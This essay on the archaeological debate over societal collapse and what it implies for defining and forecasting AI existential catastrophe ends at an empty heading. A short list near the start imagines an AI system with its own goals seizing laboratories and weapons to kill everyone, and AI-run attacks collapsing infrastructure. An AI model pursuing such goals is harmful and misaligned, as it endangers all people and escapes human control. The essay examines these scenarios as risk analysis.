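# What the Debate over Societal Collapse Implies for Defining and Forecasting AI Catastrophe

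## Why does a dispute about ancient collapses matter for AI catastrophe?

Societal collapse is the rapid breakdown of a society's political and social order. Historians and archaeologists apply the term to the end of the Western Roman Empire, the abandonment of the Maya cities in the southern lowlands of Central America, and the destruction of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, among other cases. They disagree about how many of them qualify. Collapse skeptics, who don't form a single school, argue that most of the famous collapses were partial or slow, or that so much continued afterward that "transformation" is a better word.

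Writers on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity loses its whole future, use much of the same vocabulary. They count advanced AI among the gravest dangers and ask whether it could bring down civilization, whether the survivors would rebuild, and whether a tyranny armed with AI could last forever. Nobody has seen any of this happen, so arguments about AI catastrophe usually rely on claims about how older societies broke up, recovered or endured. If those claims rest on a misreading of the historical evidence, the conclusions about AI are weaker than they look.

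### What archaeologists mean by collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) defined collapse as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", and much of the later literature starts from this definition. Complexity here means, roughly, how many ranks and specialists a society has and how tightly a center coordinates them. When a society loses complexity, its hierarchies flatten, work becomes less specialized, central control weakens, monumental building and trade decline, and political units become smaller.

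Tainter counts a loss of complexity as a collapse only if the society had held its level of complexity, or been building toward it, for more than one or two generations, and the loss took no more than a few decades. The first condition excludes the short-lived Carolingian Empire. He calls slower or milder losses weakness or decline.

For Tainter, collapse is primarily a political process, and the harm to people varies enormously. China's Western Chou dynasty lost power in 771 BC, when invaders sacked its capital. The next five and a half centuries brought division and war, but also Confucius and the rival schools that founded Chinese philosophy. In Mycenaean Greece, the number of occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 40 in the eleventh, and estimates of the population loss run from 75 to 90 percent. Tainter counts both as collapses, so a reader who knows only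 that a society collapsed in his sense cannot tell whether most of its people died.

The popular picture of collapse is bleaker and more uniform, and it owes much to Jared Diamond, a physiologist and best-selling writer on the fates of societies. In his Stanford lecture *Ecological Collapses of Pre-industrial Societies*, Diamond (2000) said that Polynesian settlers cut down Easter Island's forest and so lost their canoes, their soil and most of their wild food. In his account, the population had reached about 10,000 before three-quarters of it died through starvation, war and cannibalism. He compared the islanders to humanity in a worldwide crisis, when we too would have nowhere to flee and nobody to ask for help. In the prologue to his book *Collapse*, he wonders whether tourists will one day stare at the remains of New York's skyscrapers as they now stare at overgrown Maya cities.

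Diamond's book defines collapse as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time. A lasting loss of people is therefore enough for Diamond, whereas Tainter requires a rapid loss of organization. Diamond's account is also more careful than the impression readers took from it. He stresses that many societies never collapsed, and he thought that much lower living standards were a far likelier future for the modern world than extinction or an apocalyptic end to industrial civilization.

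Skeptics object more to the picture of collapse than to any single definition. Middleton's survey *Understanding Collapse* argues that writers have built misleading myths around ancient collapses and overlooked the resilience of the people who lived through them. Jehn's (2023) review of the field, *Mapping out collapse research*, reports that some anthropologists accuse Diamond of cherry-picking his evidence. Jehn also thinks that much of the quarrel is about words, since both camps usually agree that a society changed greatly and lost complexity. The skeptics were writing about ancient societies, so anyone who uses their findings to argue either way about AI is making an inference that the skeptics did not make.

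### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord, building on the work of Nick Bostrom, gave existential risk its best-known definition. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, calls a risk existential if it threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the destruction itself. By potential Ord means the whole range of futures still open to humanity, including those that depend on inventions nobody has made yet. He sorts existential catastrophes into three kinds, according to what the world would get stuck with. With AI as the cause, they might look like this:

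- Extinction: an AI system with goals of its own gains control of laboratories and weapons and kills everyone.
- Unrecoverable collapse: AI-run attacks wreck power, food supply and government in every country, and the survivors never rebuild.
- Unrecoverable dystopia: a world government uses AI to watch and police its subjects so closely that no opposition can ever form.

We don't need historical evidence to know that extinction is permanent. Ord's other two kinds of existential catastrophe, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, differ from ordinary disasters only because humanity can't recover from them. He applies this condition strictly, so new dark ages, terrible as they would be, don't count if humanity eventually comes out of them.

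Irreversibility separates an existential catastrophe from a global one. A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide, whether or not anyone can undo it. According to the EA Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse must be both global and irreversible to be existential. Ord's second chapter borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a nuclear war kills 99 percent of humanity and the survivors' descendants rebuild everything after a dark age lasting centuries. The war would be the worst event in history up to then, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. A regime that took over without killing anyone could be one if it never ended.

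Suppose an AI-directed attack shuts down the world's electricity and billions starve. Whether this is an existential catastrophe or only a global one depends on what people manage to do over the following centuries. Survivors couldn't observe that, so they would have to forecast it, and so would anyone estimating the risk today. Philosophers also dispute whether lost potential is the right test for an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, weighs it against definitions based on lost value.

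### Where history enters the argument

The two literatures use the word "collapse" for very different events. Ord reserves it for a worldwide return, at least temporarily, to a pre-agricultural way of life, without cities, writing or law. By that standard the end of Rome was not a collapse, and Ord can say that civilization has never collapsed, even across a single continent. Manheim (2020), in *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, says that civilizations can collapse and points to local cases. Both claims are true under the definitions they use. But combining the frequency of collapses in lists like Manheim's or Tainter's with the severity of scenarios like Ord's wrongly implies a disaster that is both common and nearly total.

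Changing the definition of collapse can also change which AI outcomes deserve alarm. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that the breakup of the colonial empires in the twentieth century counts as a collapse if the word means a loss of hierarchy, though most people welcome it. They would define collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. Suppose AI systems ran an increasingly complex economy in which most humans could no longer get food. That society would have collapsed by their definition but not by Tainter's, which requires a loss of complexity.

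History enters again through the assumed chance of recovery. The arithmetic is short:

P(unrecoverable collapse) = P(global collapse) × P(no recovery, given global collapse)

Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a global collapse. If humanity would rebuild after nine in ten such collapses, the chance of an existential catastrophe from collapse is 1 percent. If it would rebuild after only half of them, the chance is 5 percent. The fivefold difference comes entirely from a belief about how often survivors would rebuild.

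Ord is fairly hopeful that civilization could withstand a catastrophe or recover from a collapse, largely for historical reasons. The Black Death killed up to half of Europe's people, yet European civilization survived. Civilizations have arisen independently at least seven times, and survivors of a modern collapse would start with crops, livestock and scrap metal that the first founders lacked. Historians can check the facts about the past behind these reasons, but applying them to a collapse caused by AI requires further argument.

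Third, the dispute bears on whether a bad regime could become permanent. Writers on AI speak of lock-in, a state in which some important feature of the world, such as who rules, becomes very likely to last for a very long time. Ord's dystopia is an extreme case, in which a single totalitarian state governs everyone and its technology for surveillance, indoctrination and enforcement keeps dissidents from even finding each other. Tainter's catalogue of fallen empires suggests an objection, because every state in it ended, including some that dominated their known world. Those who fear lock-in reply that AI could remove the causes of earlier regimes' collapse. Assessing that reply requires knowing why those regimes fell, which archaeologists and historians have long disputed.

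If people, institutions and customs mostly survived the famous collapses, as the skeptics' findings suggest, there is more hope for recovery after a collapse, but old hierarchies may also be less likely to fall apart by themselves.

### Reference classes and base rates

To estimate the probability of a rare event, forecasters often start from similar past cases. These cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate.

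Many Polynesian societies lived so far from anyone else that conquest by a neighbor cannot explain their fate, which makes them easier to compare than societies like Rome and its rivals. In his lecture, Diamond sorts seventeen Pacific islands, island groups or parts of them by outcome. Five flourished until Europeans arrived, including Tonga, where one society has lasted about 3,600 years. Seven, including Easter Island, suffered environmental damage and a falling population. Five, such as Henderson and Necker, were left with no inhabitants. Elsewhere in the lecture, though, he says a dozen Polynesian societies vanished, so the lecture leaves unclear how likely an island society was to disappear completely.

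| Reference class | Cases | Vanished | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every place Diamond names in the comparison | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Only those that declined or vanished | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Every place named, with the vanished raised to a dozen | 24 | 12 | 50% |

None of these is a measurement, because Diamond chose the islands to show how much outcomes varied and did not draw a fair sample. Still, the table shows how much an answer can change when only the list of cases changes. The first row covers island societies in general. The second covers societies already in trouble, so it is more relevant to someone asking about recovery after a disaster.

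Tainter's catalogue cannot show how often societies collapse, because it includes only societies that did. He stopped adding cases once more of them seemed redundant, and he guessed that hundreds or thousands of other collapses had left no written record. His list can still help answer what tends to happen after a collapse.

Some scholars doubt that the past can yield forecasts at all. *Inspirational Collapses* (2026), an essay on the website Resilience, describes the archaeological record as too contingent, context-bound and selectively preserved to support reliable predictions about the present. It favors using history instead to learn how some societies softened their decline. Jehn adds that the dangers of new technologies force researchers to extrapolate beyond historical experience.

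The hardest step in forecasting an AI-caused collapse is deciding what it resembles, which the forecaster must do before counting past cases. Like Easter Island, a whole planet in trouble would have no neighbors to turn to, but its survivors would inherit tools, seeds and written knowledge from an industrial world. If the AI systems that caused the collapse were still running and still hostile, the survivors would also face an obstacle that no society on Diamond's or Tainter's list faced.

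## Did past societies collapse, or did they change?

Popular accounts of how civilizations end often cite Easter Island, the Classic Maya and the Western Roman Empire. Specialists have argued over all three for decades. What forecasters can learn from each case depends on what collapsed, what survived and how long the change took.

### The skeptics' argument

*Questioning Collapse* grew out of a 2006 conference panel on Jared Diamond's books. In its introduction, *Why We Question Collapse and Study Human Resilience, Ecological Vulnerability*, the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee (2010) argue that resilience, a system's ability to absorb shocks and keep its basic structure, is the rule in human history. Rulers can fall within a few years while family life and religious belief change slowly, so a society may lose its government and keep most of what its members would recognize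 as their way of life. McAnany and Yoffee accept that such changes can be painful and even catastrophic, but they think a whole social order rarely ends together with its people.

Guy Middleton, an archaeologist of Mycenaean Greece, blames much of the confusion on writers who never say what collapsed. In the opening chapter of *Understanding Collapse*, he separates five things the word can cover: single communities, political units such as kingdoms, cultures or civilizations, networks of connected states, and populations. One of these can collapse while others do not. The Black Death was a collapse of population, but Europe's states went on developing. It can also be hard to tell from empty houses why people disappeared. Detroit lost a quarter of its residents in the first decade of this century because they moved to find work, but an archaeologist who excavated the city without written records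 could mistake that for an epidemic.

Middleton thinks the word "collapse" fits political units best. On this view a civilization, meaning shared languages, customs and literature, changes but doesn't collapse. In Mesopotamia, for example, empires rose and fell for thousands of years, and scribes may have kept writing in cuneiform until the third century AD.

This usage makes it very hard for a civilization to end. Middleton cites the American senate as a sign that Rome's heritage is alive. By that test, almost any society with heirs survives, whatever happened to the people in it. Diamond raised a similar objection in his *Nature* review of *Questioning Collapse*. He thought it made no sense to call a society resilient if everyone in it died, or if it lost most of its people, its government and its writing for centuries. The book's contributors complained that the journal had asked their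 main target to review it, but his objection doesn't depend on who made it.

Tainter's position is closer to the skeptics' than to Diamond's. He argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, records and public works, which their people have to pay for. Early additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and bring less, until the society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Tainter regards collapse partly as an adaptation, because the simpler society that follows may suit its members better. Middleton replies that the theory still needs a trigger, because rising costs don't explain why a society collapsed when it did.

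Tainter (2018), reviewing *Understanding Collapse*, faulted Middleton for describing sixteen cases without defining collapse, which leaves it unclear why they belong together. He also counted 43 explanations and classed 25 of them as unexpected misfortunes, such as invaders or a change of climate. Tainter suspects that scholars raised on stories of progress would rather blame bad luck than consider that societies undermine themselves. This disagreement matters for forecasting because collapses caused mostly by bad luck have few warning signs to learn.

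### Rapa Nui

Polynesians settled Easter Island, which its people call Rapa Nui, by about 1250. Diamond's account of the island is one version of a theory often called ecocide, whose supporters date the population crash to the 1600s and put the population before it as high as 15,000. European ships first arrived in 1722, and eighteenth-century visitors estimated that the island had between 1,500 and 3,000 inhabitants. If the population did reach 15,000 and the visitors' estimates are right, it fell by 80 to 90 percent.

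A crash on that scale should have marked the islanders' DNA. When few people survive, their descendants inherit the same few sets of chromosomes, which leaves patterns that last for many generations. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota et al., 2024) reports the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris. These people lived after the supposed crash but were very probably born before the disasters of the 1860s, so their DNA can be used to test the ecocide theory separately from the effects of those disasters.

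The team used the genomes to estimate how the island's effective population size had changed over a hundred generations. Effective population size is the number of breeding individuals in an idealized population that would show the same genetic diversity, and it is usually well below the actual number of people. The estimate was lowest about 800 years before these islanders were born, around the time of the Polynesian voyages, and then rose steadily. The team then simulated island histories with and without a second crash in the 1600s and compared the simulated genomes with the real ones. Histories with no second crash fitted best, and those in which only 10 to 50 percent of the people survived did not fit.

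The simulations could not rule out a smaller fall in population, such as a quarter or a third. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues add that they can't measure the damage people did to the island's ecology from their data. The forest did disappear, through felling and probably through the rats that came with the settlers.

The four population models in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, each fitted to radiocarbon dates from the island, also show no collapse before Europeans arrived. There were too few dates to tell which model was right. Tainter, too, sees no evidence of a prehistoric collapse on the island.

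The documented catastrophe began later, in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population. Smallpox then reduced the population to about 110, a loss of 93 to 96 percent from the visitors' estimates. Knowledge of the island's script, rongorongo, was lost in the same upheaval. Middleton (2013), in *That Old Devil Called Collapse*, attributes this loss to slave raiding and Christianity.

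Diamond's comparison of Pacific islands therefore needs a correction. The story of Easter Island was too grim, but removing the island slightly raises the base rate at which troubled societies vanished, from five of twelve (42 percent) to five of eleven (45 percent). The rate rises because Easter Island was counted among the societies that did not vanish.

### The Classic Maya lowlands

The Classic Maya lived in dozens of rival kingdoms, each under a divine king, in the lowlands of what are now Guatemala, Belize and southeastern Mexico. Between about 750 and 1050 this system disappeared, along with its royal courts, palaces and carved monuments.

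Kings dated their monuments and stopped carving them when their courts failed, so the monuments are a good record of when that happened. In three regions, the carving took between 24 and 127 years to end. Only the fastest of these endings would meet Tainter's time limit for a collapse.

Skeptics of collapse mainly point to this variation. The Maya specialist James Aimers titled his 2007 review "What Maya collapse?" and opened it with a 1973 remark by an earlier specialist, E. Wyllys Andrews, who denied that Maya civilization had collapsed at all. Aimers also listed ten environmental and seven social or political causes that scholars had proposed. While kingdoms in the south broke up, other states were forming in Belize and in the Puuc hills of Yucatán. The archaeologist Joyce Marcus sees this as part of a normal cycle in which small states combine into large ones and then break up again.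 Arthur Demarest, another Maya specialist, replies that the Maya collapse was a one-way, step-by-step breakup into smaller pieces.

Some people stayed close to the ruins. *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize* (Sánchez-Morales, Beach and colleagues, 2026) reports the excavation of a settlement beside a large system of ancient canals and fields, where wet ground had preserved wooden posts. Radiocarbon dates show that its builders raised the main platform after the year 1000, when people had already left much of the upland less than a kilometer away. They used the site until the fourteenth century. Obsidian blades suggest that they still traded over long distances, and the fields lay close to water that lasted through droughts. One small community can't show how many people survived in the region, but it does show that outcomes could differ greatly within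 a kilometer.

Farther north and along the coast, Maya society remained large. *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods* reports that towns in the Postclassic period, from 1000 to the Spanish conquest, had big populations and more collective government than the Classic kingdoms. In 1517 Bernal Díaz, a soldier on a Spanish expedition, saw from his ship a Maya town bigger than any he knew in Cuba or Hispaniola. The last Maya kingdom remained independent until 1697, and about seven million Maya people live in the region today.

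Turner and Sabloff (2012), in *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands*, however, defend the word "collapse" for the central lowlands because people essentially abandoned the area's cities, waterworks and managed land. They put the loss of population near 90 percent and note that the area stayed largely empty for well over a millennium. Sabloff had written in 1986 that there was "no overall collapse" between 800 and 1200, only a realignment among Maya states. That is compatible with the 2012 paper, because in 1986 he was describing the Maya world as a whole.

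The 90 percent figure includes people who moved away, so it does not show how many died early. Turner and Sabloff describe a chain of pressures: farmers strained the land, the climate dried, merchants switched from inland to sea routes, conflict grew and the elite lost control. People then decided to move elsewhere on the peninsula.

### Western Rome

Neither side disputes that the western Roman empire's government collapsed. During the fifth century it lost one province after another, and after 476 no emperor ruled in Italy. Gothic, Frankish, Vandal and other kings divided its territory, while the eastern half of the empire carried on. The empire had split into three states in the third century and the emperor Aurelian had reunited it, so people living through the fifth century had some reason to expect another emperor to do the same.

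Historians disagree about what happened to Roman society beyond its government. In *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), Peter Brown presented the centuries from about 150 to 750 as a creative period in their own right. He wrote about bishops, holy men and new ways of thinking about the self and the divine, and traced how western Europe, Byzantium and Islam each inherited part of the ancient world. Latin, Christianity and much Roman law outlasted the western emperors. Anderson (2020), in *Review of Understanding Collapse*, reports that Middleton shares this view and hesitates to call the fall of Rome a collapse because its languages and culture continued to flourish.

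Bryan Ward-Perkins answered in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) with evidence from pottery, roof tiles and animal bones. Under the empire, even modest Italian farmers ate from well-made pottery and kept animals under tiled roofs. Afterward such goods became scarce or vanished in much of the West, low-value coins went out of use, and cattle became smaller. Ward-Perkins blamed specialization. Roman households bought from distant workshops what their ancestors had made at home, so when war cut the roads and the state stopped protecting trade, they lacked the local skills to replace those goods. In Britain, which Rome lost early in the fifth century, potters stopped using the wheel, which people there had known before the Romans came.

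The speed of Roman decline varied by region, as it did among the Maya. Britain's economy crashed within a few decades, Italy's shrank over about two centuries, and much of the eastern Mediterranean prospered through the sixth century.

Brown's evidence comes largely from religion, art and texts, much of it from the East, and Ward-Perkins's from household goods in the West, so both can be right about most of what they describe. They disagree about the word "transformation", which Ward-Perkins thinks makes a violent and impoverishing process sound gentle. The word is hard to defend for material life in fifth-century Britain, at least. Changes in population are much less certain, because people who live in wooden houses and own few pots leave little for archaeologists to find, so a poorer population can look like a smaller one.

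| | Rapa Nui | Central Maya lowlands, c. 750–1050 | Western Rome, c. 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | No sign of a large loss before 1722; about 110 people left after the 1860s | Down by nearly 90%, through both death and migration | Rome and other big cities shrank; the overall change is uncertain |
| State institutions | No state; scholars dispute whether the chiefs' power broke up before 1722 | Divine kingship and its courts ended | Imperial government ended; successor kingdoms kept some law and administration |
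| Technology and economy | Islanders lost their forest and ocean-going canoes but kept farming | City building and inland trade ended; some wetland farming lasted | Mass-produced goods and long-distance trade shrank, most of all in Britain |
| Welfare | Uncertain before contact; catastrophic in the 1860s | Drought, war and displacement; direct evidence on farmers is thin | Disputed: goods became scarcer, but skeletons grew taller |
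| Culture | Statue carving ended and the script was forgotten; the language survived | Royal monuments ended; Maya languages and writing survived elsewhere | Latin, Christianity and much Roman law survived |

The column for Rapa Nui contains the worst single episode, and outsiders caused it. Outsiders also caused the most complete collapses that the skeptics accept. Middleton's example is Hispaniola, where he puts the Taíno population in 1492 at over three million, a figure at the high end of scholars' estimates. Within a few decades only a tiny fraction of that population remained, and most of the Taíno's political organization, customs and language had been lost. The conquerors stayed, which kept the survivors from rebuilding on their own terms.

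### What people lived through

The archaeologists Michelle Hegmon and Matthew Peeples had joined calls for caution about the word "collapse", but then began to worry that their colleagues were making such events sound normal. The rise and fall of states looks ordinary over a thousand years, but not over the single lifetime of someone who lives through a fall. In *The human experience of social transformation*, Hegmon and Peeples (2018) therefore compared 18 major transformations, ten in the US Southwest and northern Mexico and eight in the North Atlantic. These included beginnings, such as the Norse settlement of Iceland, and endings, such as the emptying of the Mesa Verde region in the late thirteenth century.

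Researchers who knew each region answered a fixed set of questions and scored every answer 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. Two questions were about whether institutions broke down and whether the region lost its people. Seven more were about whether life got worse, and covered food, environment, access to land and tools, community, violence, disease and inequality of power. The team adapted most of these seven from the United Nations Development Programme's concept of human security.

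Institutions broke down severely in six of the 18 cases. The average total across the seven harm scores was 3.4 out of 7 for those six cases and 1.4 for the other twelve. Part of the gap comes from the method, because a region that empties can hardly keep its communities. Without the community question, the averages are 2.5 and 1.1 out of 6, so most of the gap remains.

Individual cases varied widely around the averages. The end of Mesa Verde scored 5.25, with hunger, violence and growing inequality. The end of the Mimbres Classic period in New Mexico scored only 2, although its institutions broke down completely. Many Mimbres people left their large villages, some for small hamlets. They gave up their pottery tradition and gained more outside connections. Iceland went through a reorganization between 1250 and 1300 with no institutional breakdown, yet it scored 2.25 because of severe winters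 and hunger. Violence rose sharply in four cases, including two where institutions held.

These results are limited because the 18 transformations come from only eight regional histories, so they aren't independent, and none involved a state on the scale of Rome. Hegmon and Peeples also point out that causes run both ways, since hungry people leave and institutions fail when their members go. Drawing on the published literature, they classify Rome as a breakdown of institutions without a major change in population, and the Classic Maya lowlands as a breakdown of institutions with one. Still, their evidence rules out reading "transformation" as benign, because daily life usually got worse when institutions failed and people left.

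Nicola Sharratt, an archaeologist who studies the aftermath of collapse in the Americas, criticizes the skeptics for a different reason. She agrees that the evidence contradicts tales of apocalypse and vanished peoples. But she argues that by stressing continuity so heavily, archaeologists have hidden how varied and fast-changing the periods after collapse were, and how inventive people had to be. The wetland settlement in Belize fits her argument. Its residents were Maya, like their predecessors, but they built a new place on new ground while the cities around them emptied. Saying only that their culture continued would leave out most of what they did.

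### Did the end of a state help the people it ruled?

Even a painful collapse might leave people better off. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott argued that the earliest states depended on taxing grain, which ripens at a predictable time and is easy to measure and store, and on keeping workers through slavery and forced labor. Their crowded towns bred disease. When such a state broke up, many of its subjects scattered to places where they could farm, herd or fish without being taxed. Archaeologists find palaces far more easily than hamlets, so a change that freed many people can look like a dark age.

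Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, extends the argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" to mean a set of hierarchies based on domination. Goliaths take hold where a few people control the weapons, where everyone depends on a resource that is easy to see, store and steal, and where leaving is difficult. Kemp argues that founding the early states caused more bloodshed than their collapse did. He writes that people's height and health improved after several Bronze Age collapses.

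Such gains would be missing from written sources, because the people who wrote them had the most to lose. An ancient lament blames the god Enlil for a storm that destroyed houses and cut off all good from the land. *The rewards of ruin*, an essay on the site Globeistan, notes that archaeologists have found no trace of such a disaster. Citing Middleton, it suggests that ordinary people in Akkad and Ur may not have noticed their empires end. Middleton also observes that Rome's slave miners lived in conditions most people would call intolerable while the empire was thriving.

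Skeletons are the best evidence for the view that collapse liberated people, but they show only the health of those who lived after it. If many others had died, each survivor would have had more land and more animals, so taller skeletons are compatible with both liberation and mass death. In the Roman case, whether living standards rose or fell also depends on the measure. The economic historians Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005), in *The biological standard of living in Europe during the last two millennia*, found that Europeans grew taller in the fifth and sixth centuries, the same period in which Ward-Perkins finds them losing their good pots and tiled roofs.

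The end of a hierarchy doesn't guarantee equality. In three of the six breakdowns that Hegmon and Peeples coded, inequality of power rose sharply. But their scoring favors the pessimists, because the questions about human security asked only whether things got worse. A collapse that freed half the population would score zero on those questions, as if nothing had changed. The scores can therefore show that people were harmed, but not whether any gains outweighed the harm.

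Kemp accepts that collapse does more harm where people depend on trade. Western Rome's fall hurt many ordinary people because their regions had specialized for a large market and had to reorganize how they lived when it disappeared. He also thinks that collapses have become more harmful as societies have grown more connected, and he applies this argument to the present. The claim that collapse helped the ruled is strongest for small, coercive states whose subjects could still feed themselves, and weakest where people relied on strangers for food and tools.

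### Where the two sides agree

Some former opponents have since written together. Middleton opens *Understanding Collapse* by criticizing news coverage of a study that blamed a modest drought for the Maya collapse, and he finds the study itself too simple. Martín Medina-Elizalde, who co-wrote that study, later wrote *Demystifying Collapse* (Haldon, Chase and colleagues, 2020) with Middleton, B. L. Turner (of Turner and Sabloff) and seven others. *Demystifying Collapse* calls for explanations that account for the different levels and speeds at which societies work and that combine climate science with history.

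Few scholars still attribute collapse to a single cause. Diamond concedes in *Collapse* that he knows of no society that fell because of environmental damage alone. Middleton (2024), in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, concludes that apocalyptic stories and environmental determinism have lost support over the past decade. Skeptics of collapse accept that governments do fall, sometimes within a generation, and that some never return. Mycenaean Greece never rebuilt its palace states, and the Greek states that arose centuries later were based on different principles.

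Both sides also accept that whole communities have occasionally disappeared, as the Norse settlements in Greenland did in the fifteenth century. Diamond imagines starving people overrunning the last well-stocked farms, while Middleton reads recent research as evidence that the inhabitants left in an orderly way. The settlements were outposts of a Norse world that survived in Iceland and Norway, so people who left had somewhere to go.

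## How often did past populations recover, and how quickly?

Rapa Nui, the Classic Maya and western Rome became famous because things went so badly there, so they can't show what usually happened after a disaster. That requires measuring many cases the same way. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic global comparison of this kind. It reanalyzed archaeological data spanning 30,000 years from sixteen regions, including the Yukon, Arctic Norway, Greece, Korea and the Australian interior, and found 154 periods when the population seems to have fallen well below its expected level.

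### Estimating population from radiocarbon dates

Nobody took a census for most of those 30,000 years, so Riris and colleagues estimated population changes from radiocarbon dates. Plants and animals take in radioactive carbon while they live, and it decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of a charred seed or a bone from how much remains. Larger populations burn more wood, eat more animals and build more houses, so they tend to leave more material to date. If archaeologists have many dates from one century and few from the next, the population may have shrunk.

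A single radiocarbon date is a spread of probability over many calendar years. Archaeologists add up the spreads of all the dates from a region to get a curve, the summed probability distribution, which rises and falls over time. Its height can be interpreted only relative to other points on the same curve, so it doesn't give a population count. Riris and colleagues merged dates from the same site that were within 50 radiocarbon years of each other, so that heavily studied sites would not appear to have had more people.

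The curve can also dip by chance. To find the dips that chance doesn't easily explain, the team fitted a model of exponential growth to each region, simulated 1,000 sets of dates from it, and drew a band containing 90 percent of the simulated results. A downturn begins when the real curve drops below this band and ends when it comes back inside. The team ignored downturns of ten years or less, which are more likely to be artifacts of the method.

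Under this definition, a downturn can end while the population is still smaller than it was at the start. It can also continue after the population has passed its starting size, if the model predicted a still larger population.

### What the 154 downturns looked like

The median downturn lasted 98 years. Of the 154 downturns, 47 lasted less than 50 years, 48 lasted 100 to 500 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. On average, downturns reached their lowest point a little more than halfway through, so recovery took nearly as long as decline.

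Riris and colleagues gave each downturn two scores, based on the curve's height at the start (b), lowest point (x) and end (e) of the downturn.

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Resistance measures how well the population held up, from 0 if the curve fell to nothing to 1 if it didn't fall at all. Resilience measures how much of the loss the population had recovered by the end of the downturn, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

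Suppose a population curve starts at 100, falls to 40 and ends at 80. The fall is 60, so resistance is 1 − 120/160, or 0.25. The remaining shortfall is 20, so resilience is 120/80 − 1, or 0.5. The population has regained 40 of the 60 it lost, so a resilience of 0.5 means regaining two-thirds of the loss.

A resistance score of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of one-third, not one-half, which makes one of the main results ambiguous. Riris and colleagues report that 53 downturns, about a third, had resistance values that dropped by more than 50 percent from the earlier level. This could mean that the population curve itself fell by more than half, or that the resistance score was below 0.5, in which case the loss was more than one-third.

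Most downturns were milder than that on either reading. Median resistance ranged from 0.65 for downturns with environmental causes to 0.79 for those with mixed causes. Under the formula, these scores correspond to falls of about 21 and 12 percent.

In 133 downturns (86 percent), the curve ended below its starting level, often because a new downturn interrupted the recovery. About 40 percent of downturns still ended with the population back at 90 percent of its starting level, but that level is easy to reach after a small loss. A population that has shrunk by 12 percent has to regain only two points. The median resilience, 0.64, is more informative. For a population that ended below its starting level, it corresponds to regaining about 78 percent of the loss.

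The resilience score is misleading when a population recovers beyond its starting level. The table keeps the starting level at 100 and the low at 40, and changes only the final level.

| End of downturn | Resilience score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | No recovery |
| 80 | 0.5 | Two-thirds of the loss regained |
| 100 | 1 | Full recovery |
| 120 | 0.5 | Population larger than before |
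| 180 | −0.14 | Population much larger than before |

The formula measures only the distance from the starting level, so a population that ends 20 points above it gets the same score as one that ends 20 points below. A large enough overshoot produces a negative score. The Central China Plains, the Korean Peninsula and the Caribbean had significantly lower resilience scores than the other regions, and 11 of their downturns, or 39 percent, had negative scores. Riris and colleagues recognize that people there recovered faster than the norm, so ranking regions by this score would put some of the best recoveries at the bottom.

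### Do frequent downturns make a population hardier?

Riris and colleagues then tested what distinguished the populations that lost less and recovered more. They considered the frequency of downturns, their cause, how people got their food, how early the low point came, and whether the culture changed, while allowing for differences between regions. Only frequency remained in the final models. Populations that had downturns more often fell less and ended closer to their starting level. Frequency accounted for 46 percent of the variation in resistance and 29 percent in resilience.

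Riris and colleagues found that the type of disaster made no detectable difference to either score, though they had no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns. Farming and herding peoples had downturns more often than people who lived by marine foraging, mixed subsistence or small-scale food production. The researchers see a trade-off in which farming and herding exposed people to more downturns, but living through downturns repeatedly made people better at coping with them. They speculate that survivors learned more about their land and strengthened ties with their neighbors, and that some downturns led people to invest in infrastructure.

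They also point to a parallel in ecology. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* (Cole, Bhagwat and Willis, 2014) found that forests grew back faster where disturbances had been more frequent over the long run. But they acknowledge that other researchers treat slowing recovery under increasing disturbance as a warning that a system is losing its resilience. They think the findings may differ because recent human damage is mostly unlike natural disturbance.

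At least part of the result for human populations may come from how the team calculated frequency. They divided each downturn's number in the region's sequence by the length of that same downturn, then multiplied by 1,000. If a region's fourth downturn lasts 40 years, its frequency is 4/40 × 1,000, or 100 per millennium. If another region's fourth downturn lasts 400 years, its frequency is 10. The first population counts as disturbed ten times as often, even though both have been through three earlier downturns.

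A short downturn also leaves a population less time to shrink, so short downturns would tend to be both "frequent" and mild even if people had learned nothing from earlier ones. A fairer test would count only the earlier downturns and divide by the number of years over which they occurred. Until someone runs that test, the claim that past hardship made populations better at recovering is plausible but unproven.

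China's last imperial dynasty, the Qing, is a warning against applying the idea to governments. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, describe how the Qing dealt with serious ecological shocks through the eighteenth century, partly by distributing grain from state granaries. In the nineteenth century, similar shocks hit a state with corrupt and neglected granaries, too little farmland for its people and many ambitious men shut out of office. The result was a sharp rise in internal war, including the enormous Taiping rebellion, and the dynasty fell in 1911 despite its experience of earlier shocks.

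### Who is missing from the sample?

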